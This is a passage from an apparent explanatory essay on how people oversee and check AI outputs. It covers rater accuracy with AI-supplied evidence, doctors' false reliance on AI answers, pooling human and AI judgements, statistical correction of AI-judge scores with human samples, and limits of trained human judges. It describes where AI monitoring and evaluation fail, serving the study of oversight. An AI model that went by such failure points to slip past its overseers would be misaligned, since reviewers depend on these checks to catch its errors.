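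A reader trained in statistics would be cautious about that winner, because even if none of the nine forms worked, there would be up to a one-in-five chance that at least one would look significantly better. The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is also uncertain, because the raters who saw the evidence took part later, and many had practised on earlier rounds. By the final round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. In that round, the evidence no longer helped raters on the hard sentences, and the fullest form of assistance made them less accurate.

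The 7.6-point improvement with practice was larger than the gain from the best form of help. Better raters may have been more likely to return, though, so practice may not account for all of the improvement. Jain and colleagues also offered to double raters' pay for 80% accuracy, but overall accuracy on the hard sentences did not improve significantly.

Evidence cited for an AI's answer can also mislead people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an AI model's help. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer 34% of the time when no cited source seemed to support it, and 77% of the time when one did. But when doctors were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if no cited source seemed to support the AI, and 35% of the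 time if one did. The doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have approved the source because they already liked the answer.

Another option is to not show people the AI's opinion, so that their judgements stay independent of it, and to combine the two afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that pooling human and AI judgements this way improves accuracy.

### Costs, shelf life and remaining errors

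Dividing the work saves a lot of human time. Jain and colleagues' raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round. At the $15 an hour that Shi and colleagues paid, 5.5 ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences would cost about $6,300. Rating only the 280 hard ones would cost about $900, or somewhat more because hard sentences take longer. A half-hour lesson for all 475 raters would cost about $3,600. However, trained people had to write demonstrations for the fact-checker to learn from, and a smaller company might not be able to afford that.

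If people judge only the 280 hard sentences, a developer needs far fewer people and can train each one for longer.

People who learned Bayes' formula lost most of the skill within weeks, whereas software applies its formula every time. But tools need refitting when the model or the work changes, because a confidence threshold suits one AI fact-checker and one group of raters, and a correction formula suits one mix of cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, the best form of assistance stopped helping once raters had improved. The law of large numbers will still apply to next year's model, so an overseer who remembers it won't need a new lesson.

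Every remedy also leaves some errors uncorrected. Pooling judgments reduces the errors people make independently, but not the ones they share. If Epping and colleagues' labellers had made independent errors, a majority vote of nine who each missed 35 to 40% of cancerous cells would have missed 17 to 27%. The actual vote missed 28%, probably because nearly everyone misjudged some of the images.

Dividing the work between the AI and human raters leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. Based on the published percentages, the AI fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no rater had to check. Even if people had judged all the other sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%. To find these errors, someone would have to think to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, about eight in every hundred of which would be wrong.

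*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software, evalstats, that builds this check into an evaluation. An AI judge scores every answer, and the software picks some at random for people to score too. The basic correction is simple:

corrected average = AI's average on all answers + average of (human score − AI score) on the sample

If the AI's average is 7.0 and people score the sampled answers 0.5 lower than the AI does, the corrected average is 6.5. In one simulated comparison, the true difference was 1.5 points. The AI judge's estimate averaged 0.24, while the corrected estimate was 1.46. The correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of the simulations.

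The paper also describes a team that follows what it has read about good practice. The team averages the scores of six AI judges from six companies and finds a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. Reassured, it runs ordinary statistical tests on the AI scores without allowing for the remaining disagreement with people, a mistake the software would prevent only if the team used it.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings such a design needs. The number depends on how well the AI's ratings predict people's, and it is more efficient to collect extra human ratings for the kinds of output where the AI predicts them badly. A developer can't use either method to check whether the human scores are right. If raters share a blind spot, the correction adjusts the AI's average to match their mistaken scores.

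### Doubts about trained judges

Bowkis and colleagues have doubts about trained judges and about other aids, such as clearer interfaces and structured discussion among reviewers. They are concerned with research questions on which human judgement is systematically wrong and experts disagree. A trained judge might weigh the evidence better and still not understand what an experiment means for the next model.

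The results with doctors and radiologists support part of this view, since training and experience did not prevent large errors on cases that experts could have got right. They don't settle the question, because none of those people had learned to weigh statistical evidence, and the study of doctors had no untrained comparison group. Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned with future systems. A lesson that helps people judge today's models may be worth teaching even if it doesn't help with later ones.

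They place more hope in methods that break a hard question into easier ones, but they think these methods still depend on human judgement. For instance, someone would have to decide how much can be learned about a new model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Someone would also have to combine the partial answers, and existing methods can't do that satisfactorily when the answers share sources of error.

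The simpler remedies also depend on human judgement, mostly that of the people who design them. If a developer plants only crude examples of misbehaviour, raters will practise on an unrepresentative sample. If nine raters read the same AI explanation before voting, their votes are not independent. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring raters' accuracy on a separate set of cases with the real mix of good and bad, but a manager who doesn't understand base rates might use the balanced set for this as well as for feedback. A short lesson could cover all of these mistakes, and only a few people at a company would need it.

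But people who know the rule may not be able to follow it. Jain and colleagues chose their 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They call this a key limitation and leave testing the method on new sentences to future work.
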